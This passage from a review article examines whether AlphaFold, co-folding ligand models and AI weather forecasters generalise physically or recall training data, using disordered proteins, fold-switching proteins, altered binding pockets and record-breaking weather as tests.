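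But it can't be the whole explanation. The study names five proteins in which more than 70% of residues were hallucinations. Less than 25% of each protein is outside the disordered regions, so at least 45% must be disordered residues for which AlphaFold 3 confidently predicted a structure. Two of the five, FapB and FapC, are building blocks of amyloid, a fibre in which protein chains stack in a regular pattern, so AlphaFold 3 may be predicting their shape in the fibre. The study could allow for this only where DisProt recorded a change of structure, and DisProt recorded none for 45 of the 72 proteins.

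Another test suggests that this happens more widely. The researchers repeated the predictions for 17 of the proteins with context-driven disagreements, this time including a molecule that each protein binds. The order and disorder labels stayed the same for 89% of residues. If the first predictions had shown the proteins in their unbound form, adding the molecule would probably have changed more labels.

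Helices are the most common false structure in AlphaFold 2. Sarti and Cazals (2026), in *Fold or flop*, examined 273 DisProt proteins that have no experimental structure. They counted how many of the residues known to be disordered AlphaFold 2 had placed in a helix or strand. They also grouped the predictions by packing, using the number of neighbours that each residue has within 10 Å. A residue in a lone helix has about 12, six on either side, and the number barely changes along the helix. In some groups where the number of neighbours varied this little, up to 80% of the disordered residues had a predicted structure, mostly long helices. (One sentence in the paper's methods describes the count the other way round, but the results and the figure agree on this version.)

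The 80% applies to the worst groups, and the average over all 273 proteins would be lower. The count also includes helices and strands of any pLDDT, so some of them were already marked as low-confidence. To find doubtful regions that pLDDT doesn't flag, Sarti and Cazals built a score called abstraqt, which rates how plausible the packing around each residue is. In 480 of 23,393 predicted human structures, or 2%, at least half of the residues had a pLDDT of 70 or more but a poor abstraqt score. Most of the residues on which the two scores disagreed were in long, bent helices. The researchers couldn't measure abstraqt's accuracy in the usual way because the labels used to train it are uncertain, so a poor score is a reason to suspect a structure but doesn't prove it wrong.

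Some long helices are real, too. Alderson and colleagues cite estimates that 0.2% to 1.5% of human proteins contain a helix that is stable on its own. Other long helices form when two chains wind around each other. Neither the AlphaFold 3 study nor the count in *Fold or flop* can fully separate an invented structure from one that the protein takes under other conditions.

### 4E-BP2, a protein with several shapes

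Many disordered regions fold when they bind a partner or when the cell attaches a chemical group to them. This behaviour, called conditional folding, is the best defence of AlphaFold's confident predictions in these regions. The protein 4E-BP2 illustrates both the strength and the limits of that defence.

4E-BP2 is a 120-residue protein that slows protein production by binding eIF4E, another protein, which cells need to start translating most messenger RNAs. 4E-BP2 is disordered on its own, but when it binds eIF4E, a short segment starting at residue 54 becomes a helix. The two bind tightly, with half of the 4E-BP2 bound when the concentration of free eIF4E is only 3.2 nanomolar (the dissociation constant).

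Cells release eIF4E by attaching phosphate groups to 4E-BP2. Bah, Vernon and colleagues (2015), in *Folding of an intrinsically disordered protein by phosphorylation as a regulatory switch*, used NMR to show that phosphates on residues 37 and 46 make residues 18 to 62 fold into a four-stranded sheet, which partly buries the segment that binds eIF4E. The dissociation constant rises to 267 nanomolar with these two phosphates and to 12,320 nanomolar with phosphates at all five sites, which makes binding almost 4,000 times weaker than with none. The phosphates also carry electric charge, which might have repelled eIF4E without any folding. To check this, the researchers changed two residues so that the protein could no longer fold. With all five phosphates, this version still bound eIF4E with a dissociation constant of 36 nanomolar, so most of the weakening comes from the fold.

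AlphaFold 2 received only the protein's sequence, with no phosphates and no eIF4E. Yet Alderson and colleagues found that the strands in its model match those of the phosphorylated protein to within 0.35 Å. It can't have memorised that structure, because its training data excluded structures solved by NMR. However, residues 56 to 62 of the model form a helix, which resembles the shape 4E-BP2 takes when bound to eIF4E. The model thus combines parts of the switch's "on" and "off" forms, which Alderson and colleagues say don't coexist. *Non-cooperative 4E-BP2 folding with exchange between eIF4E-binding and binding-incompatible states*, a later paper from the group that discovered the fold, reports that even the phosphorylated region alternates between strands and helices.

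The model of 4E-BP2 is an excellent guide to the strands in the phosphorylated form, but it is wrong for the free protein, where its confidence scores are the same. pLDDT estimates how well a prediction would match an experimental structure, and the experimental structures of 4E-BP2 show folded forms, so these scores don't necessarily mean that pLDDT has failed. It doesn't estimate how often the protein takes that shape, or under what conditions.

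### How many confident predictions this explains

4E-BP2 is one of many such cases. Alderson and colleagues collected about 1,400 regions known to fold conditionally, and AlphaFold 2 made confident predictions for 58.9% of their residues, compared with 14.3% of all human residues that a disorder program had flagged as disordered. Genetics provides independent evidence that the predicted structures aren't pure invention. Disease-causing mutations are about four times as frequent, per residue, in the confidently predicted disordered regions as in those with pLDDT below 50, a difference that would otherwise have no obvious explanation.

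But pLDDT is only a moderate guide to which disordered regions fold. Its area under the curve for separating regions that fold from those not known to fold was 0.76, ranging from 0.63 to 0.93 depending on the database used for examples. Even when a region folds, the predicted shape may be wrong. Anbo, Sakuma and colleagues (2023), in *How AlphaFold2 Predicts Conditionally Folding Regions*, compared AlphaFold 2's models with the shapes that such regions take when bound, and found excellent agreement for some and poor agreement for others.

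Alderson and colleagues estimate that 15% to 25% of human disordered regions fold conditionally. They get the upper figure by dividing the roughly 15% for which AlphaFold 2 is confident by the roughly 60% of known cases that it finds. This assumes that every confident prediction is a true case of conditional folding, and nobody knows the error rate. If a third of them were false, the same calculation would give about 17%. Either way, most human disordered regions probably function without ever folding into a stable structure, and a confident prediction for one of those would be wrong whatever partner the region binds.

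### Predicting the whole ensemble

In 2021 Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues suggested that new methods might predict a distribution over a protein's possible states. Several groups now do this for disordered regions. CALVADOS, from the University of Copenhagen, simulates the chain as a string of beads, one per residue, with forces its developers tuned to match experiments on disordered proteins. AlphaFold-Metainference, from the University of Cambridge, uses the distances AlphaFold predicts to steer a simulation, so that they hold on average over many shapes rather than in each one.

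To score an ensemble, researchers calculate what an experiment would have measured if the ensemble were right:

$$\chi^2=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i f_k(x_i)-m_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the predicted shapes and $w_i$ is the share of the time that the protein spends in it. $f_k(x_i)$ is what measurement $k$ would show if the protein always had that shape. The experiment actually gave $m_k$, with an uncertainty of $\sigma_k$, and there are $K$ measurements in total. A result around 1 means that the ensemble fits the data about as well as the experimental error allows. (Some types of measurement need a more complicated average.)

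Suppose NMR measures the helix content of the segment in ACTR as 0.4, with an uncertainty of 0.1. A single structure with a permanent helix would have a helix content of 1. That differs from the measurement by six times the uncertainty, so it adds 36 to the sum. An ensemble with the helix in 40% of its shapes matches the measurement and adds nothing.

This is a fairer test than comparing two structures, but a wrong ensemble can still pass it. Suppose a second segment is also a helix 40% of the time. The two helices might always form together or never do, which could greatly affect how a partner binds both. Each segment's average would be 0.4 either way, so these measurements couldn't distinguish the two ensembles. Weather forecasts are easier to test because each ensemble is compared with one actual outcome, and over many days the CRPS rewards the true probabilities. A typical experiment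 on a disordered protein measures only the average over a huge number of molecules.

More kinds of measurement narrow the choice. Small-angle X-ray scattering, for example, shows how spread out the chain is on average. But an "experimental ensemble" is usually the output of software that searches for a set of shapes consistent with the data. Such ensembles are also rare. According to Alderson and colleagues, they provide a tiny fraction of the structural information that exists for folded proteins, so ensemble predictors have no record comparable to AlphaFold's at CASP.

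## Proteins unlike those in the training data: new folds, second folds and new binding sites

Researchers can test AlphaFold on proteins unlike those it was trained on by comparing its predictions with measured structures, as long as the proteins have stable structures to measure. Its accuracy depends heavily on what is new about the protein. AlphaFold usually predicts a new fold correctly if the protein has enough known relatives. It is unreliable when a protein has two folds or folds differently from its relatives. When a small molecule binds in a way that no training structure resembles, AlphaFold 3 and its competitors misplace it most of the time.

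The same tests give clues to how the networks reach their answers. A network might recall a similar structure from its training data and output something close to it. It might instead have learned some physics that applies to any molecule, such as which atoms attract each other. A network for proteins might also be good at working out from an alignment which residues touch, so it could predict a new fold with little physics and nothing to recall. A network that relies on recall should fail when its training data contain nothing similar, and one that relies on alignments should fail when a protein has few relatives. A network that has learned the physics should still predict well in both cases.

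### New folds

The best recent evidence on single proteins comes from CASP16, the 2024 round of CASP. According to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, predictors missed none of the folds. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' overview of the round, covers 54 proteins or parts of proteins. For 33, the best prediction scored at least 90 out of 100 for how well it matched the path of the chain. Eighteen of the other 21 came from proteins with 500 residues or more, so size seems to have caused more trouble than novelty.

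However, a CASP target only has to be unpublished, so its fold may already be in the Protein Data Bank. CASP16 also had very few targets with small alignments. AlphaFold 2's good results on the 215 recent crystal structures in Google DeepMind's review are better evidence about proteins unlike those in the training data, because those 215 probably had no known structure similar enough to help solve them.

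AlphaFold 2 and similar networks also predict many structures that match nothing in the archive. *Investigating the ability of deep learning-based structure prediction to extrapolate* (Greenshields-Watson, Abanades and Deane, 2024) describes two surveys of such predictions. One found 25 new superfamilies among more than 365,000 confident AlphaFold 2 structures. The other found no close match for more than 125,000 of a million confident predictions from ESMFold, which uses a language model of protein sequences instead of an alignment. But neither survey confirmed its new structures by crystallography, and the structures may be new combinations of large pieces from the training data.

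Retraining a network without certain structures is a cleaner test, because the researchers control what the training data lack. In 2024, the developers of OpenFold, an open-source version of AlphaFold 2, removed nearly all helices or nearly all sheets from the training data, and the retrained networks still generalised well. But as Greenshields-Watson and colleagues point out, some signal of the missing class always remained, so the networks were probably learning from a few examples rather than none.

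Greenshields-Watson and colleagues ran a stricter version of the experiment on antibodies. An antibody binds its target with six loops, five of which usually take one of a limited set of shapes. The researchers retrained ABodyBuilder2, a network that predicts only antibodies, after removing every example of a particular loop shape. The retrained networks could apply a shape learned from loops of one length to loops of another, but they consistently failed on shapes very different from anything left in the training data. Putting back a very small number of examples restored accuracy.

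The result may not apply to AlphaFold, because ABodyBuilder2 learned from only about 3,500 antibodies and a loop isn't a whole fold. If it does apply, it would explain how AlphaFold can succeed on new folds. Helices, strands and common turns appear thousands of times in the training data, and a new fold may need only a new arrangement of them, which AlphaFold can infer from the alignment.

### When related sequences give no help

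AlphaFold's need for related sequences also limits its predictions of antibodies bound to their targets. When two proteins have interacted for millions of years, their surfaces have evolved together, and the sequence alignment shows where they touch. An antibody has not evolved with its target in this way, because the immune system produces it within weeks of an infection.

*Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that over 30% of the complexes, particularly those with antibodies, were highly challenging, and that each group correctly predicted only about a quarter of the challenging ones. A network that had learned how protein surfaces attract each other would depend much less on the proteins' shared evolutionary history.

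One group, kozakovvajda, succeeded on more than 60% of the antibody targets. The group started with physics-based docking, in which a program tries many ways of fitting two known shapes together, and refined the results with versions of AlphaFold. But there were only eight antibody targets, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the success came from the docking.

Some newer models do better than AlphaFold 3 on antibodies. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) tested several models on 170 contacts between antibodies and their targets. AlphaFold 3 made acceptable predictions for 52% of the contacts, and OpenDDE, a 2026 model, did so for 59%. The researchers raised OpenDDE's result to 68% by giving it the internal representations of three other models as well as its own. Only 32% of these combined predictions were highly accurate, compared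 with 25% of AlphaFold 3's.

The 2026 round, CASP17, concentrated on such weak points. It gave one category to immune complexes and another to difficult proteins, including those with few relatives and those with more than 1,000 residues. According to Mao and Yang, the Nankai and Tianjin team that won the single-chain category also came first for immune complexes. Its system expands the evolutionary information given to the prediction engines, so the team still relied on related sequences. Because the first reports give rankings but no accuracies, it isn't yet clear how many complexes the team got right or whether CASP17 ended the plateau that the organisers saw in 2024.

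RNA gives another reason to doubt that structure predictors have learned physics. CASP16 included 42 RNA targets. Where no related structure was available, almost every prediction was poor, and deep learning did no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is a shortage of training data, since the Protein Data Bank released just 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. The forces between atoms are the same in RNA as in proteins, so if AlphaFold 3 had learned them in a general form from proteins, it should have needed fewer RNA structures. This argument is only suggestive, because RNA structures are held together differently from proteins.

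General-purpose AI also depends on databases. In *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2026), language models that can write and run code predicted protein structures reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, but their accuracy dropped sharply when they couldn't.

Simple recall can't explain the results for new folds, since there is no matching fold to recall. The results are consistent with a network that extracts contacts from alignments and assembles familiar local pieces to satisfy them, which doesn't require much physics.

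### Proteins with two folds, or a different fold from their relatives

Proteins with similar sequences usually fold into similar structures. The human protein BCCIP, which helps to repair DNA, is an exception. It comes in two versions, alpha and beta, whose sequences are about 80% identical but whose structures differ by more than 12 Å. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (Chakravarty, Lee and Porter, 2024) reports that AlphaFold 2 and 3 predict beta correctly but give alpha the same structure as beta. Alpha's measured structure was published in 2023, too late for either system's training data, and the most similar structure in the Protein Data Bank differed from it by 10 Å. Adding alpha's binding partner to the input made no difference.

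Chakravarty and colleagues attribute this mistake to beta-like structures in the training data. But the cause could instead be the alignment. Beta occurs widely among animals, plants and fungi, while alpha has been found only in primates and a few other species. An alignment for alpha therefore probably consists mostly of beta-like sequences, and a network that relied entirely on it would make the same mistake.

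The bacterial protein RfaH distinguishes between the two explanations. One end is normally a bundle of helices, but it refolds completely into a sheet when RfaH binds a particular DNA sequence and the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. The alignment for RfaH contains strong signals for the sheet, but AlphaFold 2 predicts the helices. The helical structure was probably in its training data.

A comparison with CFold, a network with AlphaFold 2's architecture, makes this persuasive. Bryant and Noé retrained CFold on data with only one structure for each protein that has several, and left out the helical form of RfaH. Given the same alignment as AlphaFold 2, CFold predicts the sheet form. The design and the input are the same, so the difference almost certainly comes from the training data. In this case AlphaFold 2 appears to have recalled a structure from training despite contrary evidence in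 its input.

AlphaFold's successes with two-fold proteins may also be recall of its training data. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026) describes a test in which researchers generated about 300,000 predictions with several versions of AlphaFold, using techniques that make its output more varied. AlphaFold found the second fold for 35% of the 92 proteins whose second fold was in the training data, and for one out of seven whose second fold was not.

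Seven cases are too few to show that AlphaFold does worse outside its training data. With one success in seven, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 58%. The 35% does show that AlphaFold usually fails even when the answer is in its training data.

Other results make a stronger case for recall. Porter's group had earlier developed a method that found contact signals for both folds in the alignments of 56 fold-switching proteins, so the alignments often contained information AlphaFold could have used. AlphaFold 2 also produced several second folds without an alignment, from the sequence alone and in a single pass through the network. That result could by itself reflect learned physics instead of recall, but learned physics should work just as well for proteins outside the training data, and CFold systematically failed on fold-switching proteins whose second fold it hadn't been trained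 on.

CFold did much better with smaller changes in shape, such as two domains swinging apart or a loop moving. It predicted 57% of the alternative structures missing from its training data, mostly ones that differed little or moderately from the dominant structure. Such movements leave most contacts between residues intact, so one set of contacts can roughly fit both shapes, whereas a switch from helices to a sheet replaces many contacts.

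### Changing the alignment to get the second fold

Some researchers think AlphaFold 2 can infer second folds from evolutionary signals if it gets the right sequences. Wayment-Steele and colleagues sorted the relatives of RfaH and of Mad2, which has two folds and helps control cell division, into 345 clusters of similar sequences. They gave AlphaFold 2 one cluster at a time instead of the full alignment. With 12 of the clusters, at least half of its predictions matched one of the measured folds, and together these clusters yielded both folds of both proteins. The success rate fell when the researchers shuffled the columns of these small alignments, which should destroy the signals from residues that change together.

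Lee and Porter reply that AlphaFold 2 had both folds in its training data. They gave the same 12 clusters to CFold, which hadn't been trained on the second folds, and generated 1,200 structures, none of which matched an experimental structure. They argue that CFold should have predicted each fold if the clusters contained enough information to specify it.

That reply has a weakness. Two of the RfaH clusters did lead CFold to a few helical bundles, but every structure it predicted from those clusters was wrong at the other end of the protein, which doesn't switch folds and should have given CFold no special trouble. CFold may just predict poorly from such small alignments. The results of the shuffling and CFold experiments could both hold if a cluster gives AlphaFold 2 enough information to pick out a structure from its training data, but not enough to build one from scratch. Either way, a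 biologist who didn't already know the second fold would struggle to tell the 12 useful clusters from the other 333.

In *Synthetic sequence alignments as programmable probes of learned conformational landscapes*, Gut, Kleinschmidt and Lemmin (2026) replaced the natural alignment with an artificial one. They used a design program, ProteinMPNN, to write 128 new sequences that should fold into a measured structure. They then gave AlphaFold the real protein's sequence together with this artificial alignment. Across 87 pairs of folds, their method recovered 150 of the 174 structures. Hardly any of the new sequences resembled natural ones, with only 3% having a match in a large sequence database at 50% identity.

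So an alignment that clearly indicates one fold can make AlphaFold predict it, even if AlphaFold never produces that fold from natural sequences. But the researchers had to know the structure to write the alignment, so the method can't discover an unknown fold. Gut and colleagues present it as a way of probing the networks. It also doesn't settle the argument about recall, because the proteins come from the same collection that Porter's group used, and most of those folds were in AlphaFold's training data.

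Blind tests have been discouraging. CASP16 had ten targets with more than one distinct structure, and the assessors counted five as partial successes. Only one of those five included a fairly accurate prediction of a previously unpublished state, and the Protein Data Bank already contained distant relatives in a similar state. The evidence suggests that models predict second folds by recalling structures from training, with help from the sequence alignment. No current method reliably finds a genuinely new second fold.

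### Small molecules in unfamiliar positions

Many drugs are small molecules that work by binding to a protein. Such a molecule is called a ligand, the hollow it sits in is called a pocket, and its exact position and shape there are called its pose. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and the Boltz models have similar designs and predict the structure of the protein and ligand together. Researchers call these co-folding models.

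On one widely used benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands within 2 Å of the measured pose without being given the pocket's location. The best earlier method placed 38%. In CASP16, AlphaFold 3 beat every participating group on ligands from drug companies, but those ligands were variations on known molecules, bound to well-studied proteins that already had ligand structures in the Protein Data Bank.

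*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called Runs N' Poses to test how much the success depends on such similarity. It contains 2,600 high-quality protein–ligand structures released after September 2021, the training cutoff for AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. For each one, the researchers looked for the most similar structure in the training data.

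The similarity measure multiplies the share of the pocket that the training structure also has by the overlap between the two ligands in shape and chemical features when each is in its pocket. If a training structure has 90% of the pocket but its ligand overlaps only 50% with the new one, the similarity is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. A prediction counts as a success if the ligand is within 2 Å of the measured pose and the distances between ligand and protein atoms are mostly right (an LDDT above 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 1).

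All four models did worse as similarity fell. Jang and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 29% of the benchmark's low-similarity cases, the newer ESMFold2 on 28% and Protenix on 21%. With the same definition of success, the three models scored between 61% and 64% on a more general set of 526 protein–ligand contacts. Combining several models' internal representations, which had helped so much with antibodies, never got above 29% on the low-similarity cases. The low-similarity percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 90, so AlphaFold 3 probably succeeded on only one more case than ESMFold2.

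Unfamiliar cases are also rare, which keeps average scores high. Polaris' version of *Runs N' Poses* leaves out the most common kinds of ligand. Of its 2,073 structures, only 76 have a similarity below 20%, while 477 are above 80%.

Škrinjar and colleagues checked other explanations for the pattern. It remained when they kept only one structure from each group of similar complexes, so a few overrepresented proteins weren't responsible, and it held for both large and small pockets. Many of the successes at low similarity involved molecules such as amino acids, nucleotides and the helper molecules that enzymes use, which appear in the training data with many different proteins. Without these common ligands, success rose almost linearly with similarity. This suggests that a model can learn how a molecule tends to bind if it has enough examples, but most drug-like molecules have only a few.

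The models usually found the right pocket even when they got the pose wrong. Even at similarities of only 30% to 40%, the closest training structure shared, on average, more than 60% of the protein's sequence and 80% of the pocket. Runs N' Poses therefore mostly tests new poses in familiar pockets, and is a weaker test of entirely new binding sites. It also shows why earlier tests were too easy. AlphaFold 3's developers had checked it on proteins less than 40% identical to any in the training data, but proteins that distant can still have the same fold and pocket and hold a ligand in the same way.

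### Newer models and more data

In 23% of the predictions, atoms of the ligand and the protein were impossibly close together, and in 16% the ligand had the wrong mirror-image form. Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1, uses physics-inspired corrections to prevent most such errors, but its poses were no more accurate, and their accuracy depended just as much on similarity to the training data.

More training data helps, but perhaps only by making fewer cases unfamiliar. Boltz-2 was trained on structures up to June 2023, over 25,000 more than Boltz-1 had. When Škrinjar and colleagues recalculated how similar the test cases were to Boltz-2's training data, more of them had a close match. On the cases that still had none, Boltz-2 seemed no better than Boltz-1. OpenBind aims to measure 500,000 protein–ligand structures in five years. If the pattern continues, these structures will greatly widen the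 range of proteins for which the models work, but drug researchers working outside that range will have the same trouble as now.

Other comparisons gave similar results. Walters, in *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*, notes that two newer systems, Pearl and a preview of OpenFold3, did very well on several benchmarks but still struggled with the unfamiliar cases in Runs N' Poses. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* found that co-folding models generally beat conventional docking programs but still had difficulty with new binding poses. In those tests, AlphaFold 3 did best when the protein had a large alignment, and Chai-1 did best otherwise.

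Predictions of how strongly a ligand binds have similar limits. In CASP16, the best ranking of ligands by binding strength had a correlation of just 0.42 with the measured ranking, and giving the participating groups the experimental structures didn't help. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* reports that Boltz-2 was excellent at identifying molecules that bind the protein JAK2 but worse than ordinary docking on the protein AmpC. It did best where the true binders resembled molecules in its training data.

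One study tested entirely new pockets, though with models that predict only binding strength. *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) took seven proteins and, for each, removed every complex with a similar pocket from the training data. The retrained models still scored very well on CASF-2016, a standard benchmark of 285 complexes, but did consistently worse on the pockets excluded from their training, a loss that the benchmark alone would not have revealed.

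### Altered binding sites

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) first used AlphaFold 3 to predict how the protein CDK2 binds ATP, an energy-carrying molecule. The model placed the ATP within 0.2 Å of its measured position. The researchers then changed every residue that touches the ATP, which should make this binding impossible, and ran the prediction again.

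One version replaced these residues with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes nearly everything that holds the ATP in place. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom all kept the ATP in roughly the same position. Another version used phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket and push the ATP out. Some models shifted the ATP somewhat, but two left it entirely inside the pocket, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. A third version replaced each residue with one of very different size or chemistry, and the models again left the ATP largely where it had been.

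All four models had trained on CDK2 with ATP, so they might have been recalling that one structure. The researchers therefore repeated the tests on MEK1 with an inhibitor, a structure that wasn't in the training data. Three of the four models put the inhibitor in almost the same place every time. (RoseTTAFold All-Atom had got it wrong to begin with.)

Finally, they ran AlphaFold 3 on the 285 complexes of CASF-2016. More than half of the ligands it had placed correctly stayed in the same position after the binding pockets were altered. Among its more confident predictions, 78% had the right pose before the changes and 42% to 52% afterwards. Altering the pockets therefore reduced this share, but by much less than it should have. Most of these complexes were public long before AlphaFold 3's training cutoff, so the figures may partly reflect recall of the exact structures.

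The test isn't entirely fair. The models were trained on structures in which the ligand is bound, and a co-folding model has to put the ligand somewhere because it can't output "doesn't bind". An enlarged, empty pocket may be as good a place as any, so the glycine result is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. The phenylalanine result is stronger evidence, because the ligand and the rings can't occupy the same space. Nobody has made these altered proteins in a laboratory, and with so many changes some might not even fold, but a model that had learned how atoms interact would still have avoided the overlaps.

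Changes to the ligand affected the predictions more. For a protein that binds glucose, the researchers added methyl groups to the sugar one at a time, which makes it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of its pocket after the first addition, AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually, and Boltz-1's predictions barely changed. So at least some of the models respond to a ligand's chemistry in roughly the right direction.

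*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* extends this kind of test to the structures of the proteins themselves.

### A success with hundreds of new ligands

The best evidence on the other side comes from a drug project targeting Mac1, part of a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) used previously unpublished X-ray structures of 551 ligands bound to Mac1, 489 of them clear enough to test predictions against. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å of their observed positions, Boltz-2 placed 53%, and a conventional docking program placed 40%. AlphaFold 3's accuracy had no meaningful relation to how closely a ligand resembled any in the training data, and it placed some very unusual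 ligands within 1 Å.

This study and Runs N' Poses measure similarity differently, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemical structures. Škrinjar and colleagues compared pockets and poses, so a chemically new molecule counts as familiar in their benchmark if it fills a known pocket in a known way. All the Mac1 ligands bind in the same pocket and repeat a few typical contacts, and up to 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 ligands were public before the models' training cutoffs. The models may have learned how Mac1 ligands bind and be able to apply that to new molecules. That is what a chemist needs when improving a drug against a well-studied protein, but it is less reassuring for someone starting on a new protein.

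The models did much worse when the protein changed shape. In 20 of the structures, a loop near the pocket had swung open by about 8 Å, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these movements. It found four of 19 cases of a smaller twist in the chain, and predicted the twist in eight structures where it hadn't occurred. Contacts with neighbouring molecules in the crystal may have caused some of these changes, so the misses may not all reflect weaknesses in AlphaFold 3. It still placed most of the ligands correctly. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learn typical patterns of contact between ligands and proteins more than the underlying physics.

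A typical contact pattern is more general than a remembered structure, and models may use both recall and physics to place ligands. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) examined Boltz-2 with a method that also finds structures the model rarely generates. In the three systems studied, these rare structures included physically reasonable changes of shape, which recall alone wouldn't produce. But Boltz-2 too often generated structures close to the crystal forms in its training data. Hasyim concludes that the model has learned some physics and has also memorised training data. That would explain why a model can place a new molecule in a known pocket to within 1 Å but still place ATP in a pocket that no longer has room for it.

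## Weather beyond the historical record: the evidence that AI models fall short

AI weather models also raise the question of whether a model has learned physics or is recalling its training data. A model that has learned how the atmosphere behaves should be able to forecast a heatwave hotter than any in its training data, while one that has mostly learned what past weather looked like will tend to forecast something close to that. Researchers have tested this on real record-breaking weather and on artificial records, created by deleting the strongest events from a model's training data.

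### Heat, cold and wind records

Zhang and colleagues ran the largest test on real records, using values from 2018 and 2020 that went beyond anything in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, some of them from the Siberian heatwave early that year, as well as 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

The researchers compared HRES with three AI models that produce single forecasts: GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, and FuXi, which a team in Shanghai developed. Across all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead the forecast is made). Pangu-Weather didn't, but all three AI models beat HRES on wind. For record-breaking weather alone, however, HRES was the most accurate on heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first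 few days, when the weather is most predictable, so the chaos of the atmosphere is unlikely to be the main cause of the AI models' errors.

The AI models mostly forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold ones. At a lead time of two days, their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. HRES's error on cold records hardly changed with the margin, and HRES only slightly underestimated the biggest heat and wind records.

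Zhang and colleagues suggest that the AI models behave as if their forecasts were softly capped near the most extreme value in the training data. If a model could never forecast above an old record of 38 °C, its forecast would be at least 2 degrees too low when the temperature reached 40 °C, and at least 5 degrees too low at 43 °C. A soft cap would let forecasts exceed 38 °C, but by less than the real temperature does. Nobody programmed such a limit, so it would have to be a side effect of training. HRES calculates temperatures from physical equations, which still apply when the result is unprecedented.

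The AI models also predicted too few records, while HRES predicted about the right number. But a model could predict the right number of records and get the dates wrong, so the researchers also calculated each model's recall, the share of actual records it forecast, and its precision, the share of its forecast records that actually happened. Raising every forecast by a degree would improve a model's recall but usually lower its precision. The researchers shifted each model's forecasts up and down in steps and plotted precision against recall. At the same recall, HRES had higher precision than GraphCast, so a simple upward correction wouldn't have closed the gap. GraphCast had outperformed HRES in earlier tests on milder extremes.

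### How well the result holds up

Zhang and colleagues found the same ranking for 2018, in different seasons and in most climate zones. The ranking also stayed the same when they kept only the largest exceedance per month in each grid cell, which stops a long heatwave from being counted many times, and when they defined records using the 31 days around each date instead of the calendar month.

Picking cases by what happened can favour a model that forecasts too many extremes. As a check, the researchers instead used only cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast predicted a record. HRES was still more accurate, though there were far fewer cases.

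The main comparison scores the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against its own starting states, which seem to be slightly less extreme for the same events and so may be an easier target. Another check therefore used HRES's starting states as the reference for every model, with the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. HRES again performed best, though this reference may favour it. None of the checks compared the forecasts with weather station measurements.

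This check also raises a doubt about the explanation. The operational GraphCast had extra training on data from 2016 to 2021, which include the records it was tested on, yet it still did worse than HRES on them. Rare events have little influence on training, so this doesn't rule out the soft cap, but it does suggest that a model can underestimate an extreme event even when its training data include similar events.

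Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University, called the AI models in the study an "older generation" (Tandon, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, 2026). Zhang and his colleague Sebastian Engelke said they were now testing AI models that produce ensembles and suspected similar limits (Dumé, *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*, 2026). However, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (October 2026) and *Beyond the record* (October 2026) report that AI ensembles can beat the IFS ensemble on record heat. The first paper also disputes the scoring behind the earlier result.

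Results for individual events are more mixed. In June 2021 a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada broke local records by up to 5 °C. According to Messori and colleagues, a 2025 study by Pasche and others found that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were about as accurate as HRES at individual places, but worse when errors were added up over the whole region and period. HRES had smaller errors than the AI models at short lead times, unlike in ordinary summers there, but it was worse at forecasting the sharp drop in temperature after the peak.

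In December 2022 a cold front crossed the High Plains of the United States, and temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and location better than the operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the AI models didn't reproduce the extreme temperature contrast across the front. The researchers who studied it speculate that the AI models had learned the typical speed of such fronts from past weather. If so, this helped them predict the timing because the front moved at a typical speed.

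### A missing wing of the butterfly

With real records, researchers can't choose how an event differs from the training data. They have more control if they remove part of the data themselves. Scher and Messori (2019), in *Generalization properties of feed-forward neural networks trained on Lorenz systems*, did this with Lorenz-63, a drastically simplified model of atmosphere-like chaos. It has only three variables:

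$$\dot x=\sigma(y-x),\qquad \dot y=x(\rho-z)-y,\qquad \dot z=xy-\beta z$$

The dots mean rates of change, and the constants are σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3. Plotted in three dimensions, the solution traces a shape like a butterfly's two wings. It circles one wing for a while, then crosses unpredictably to the other.

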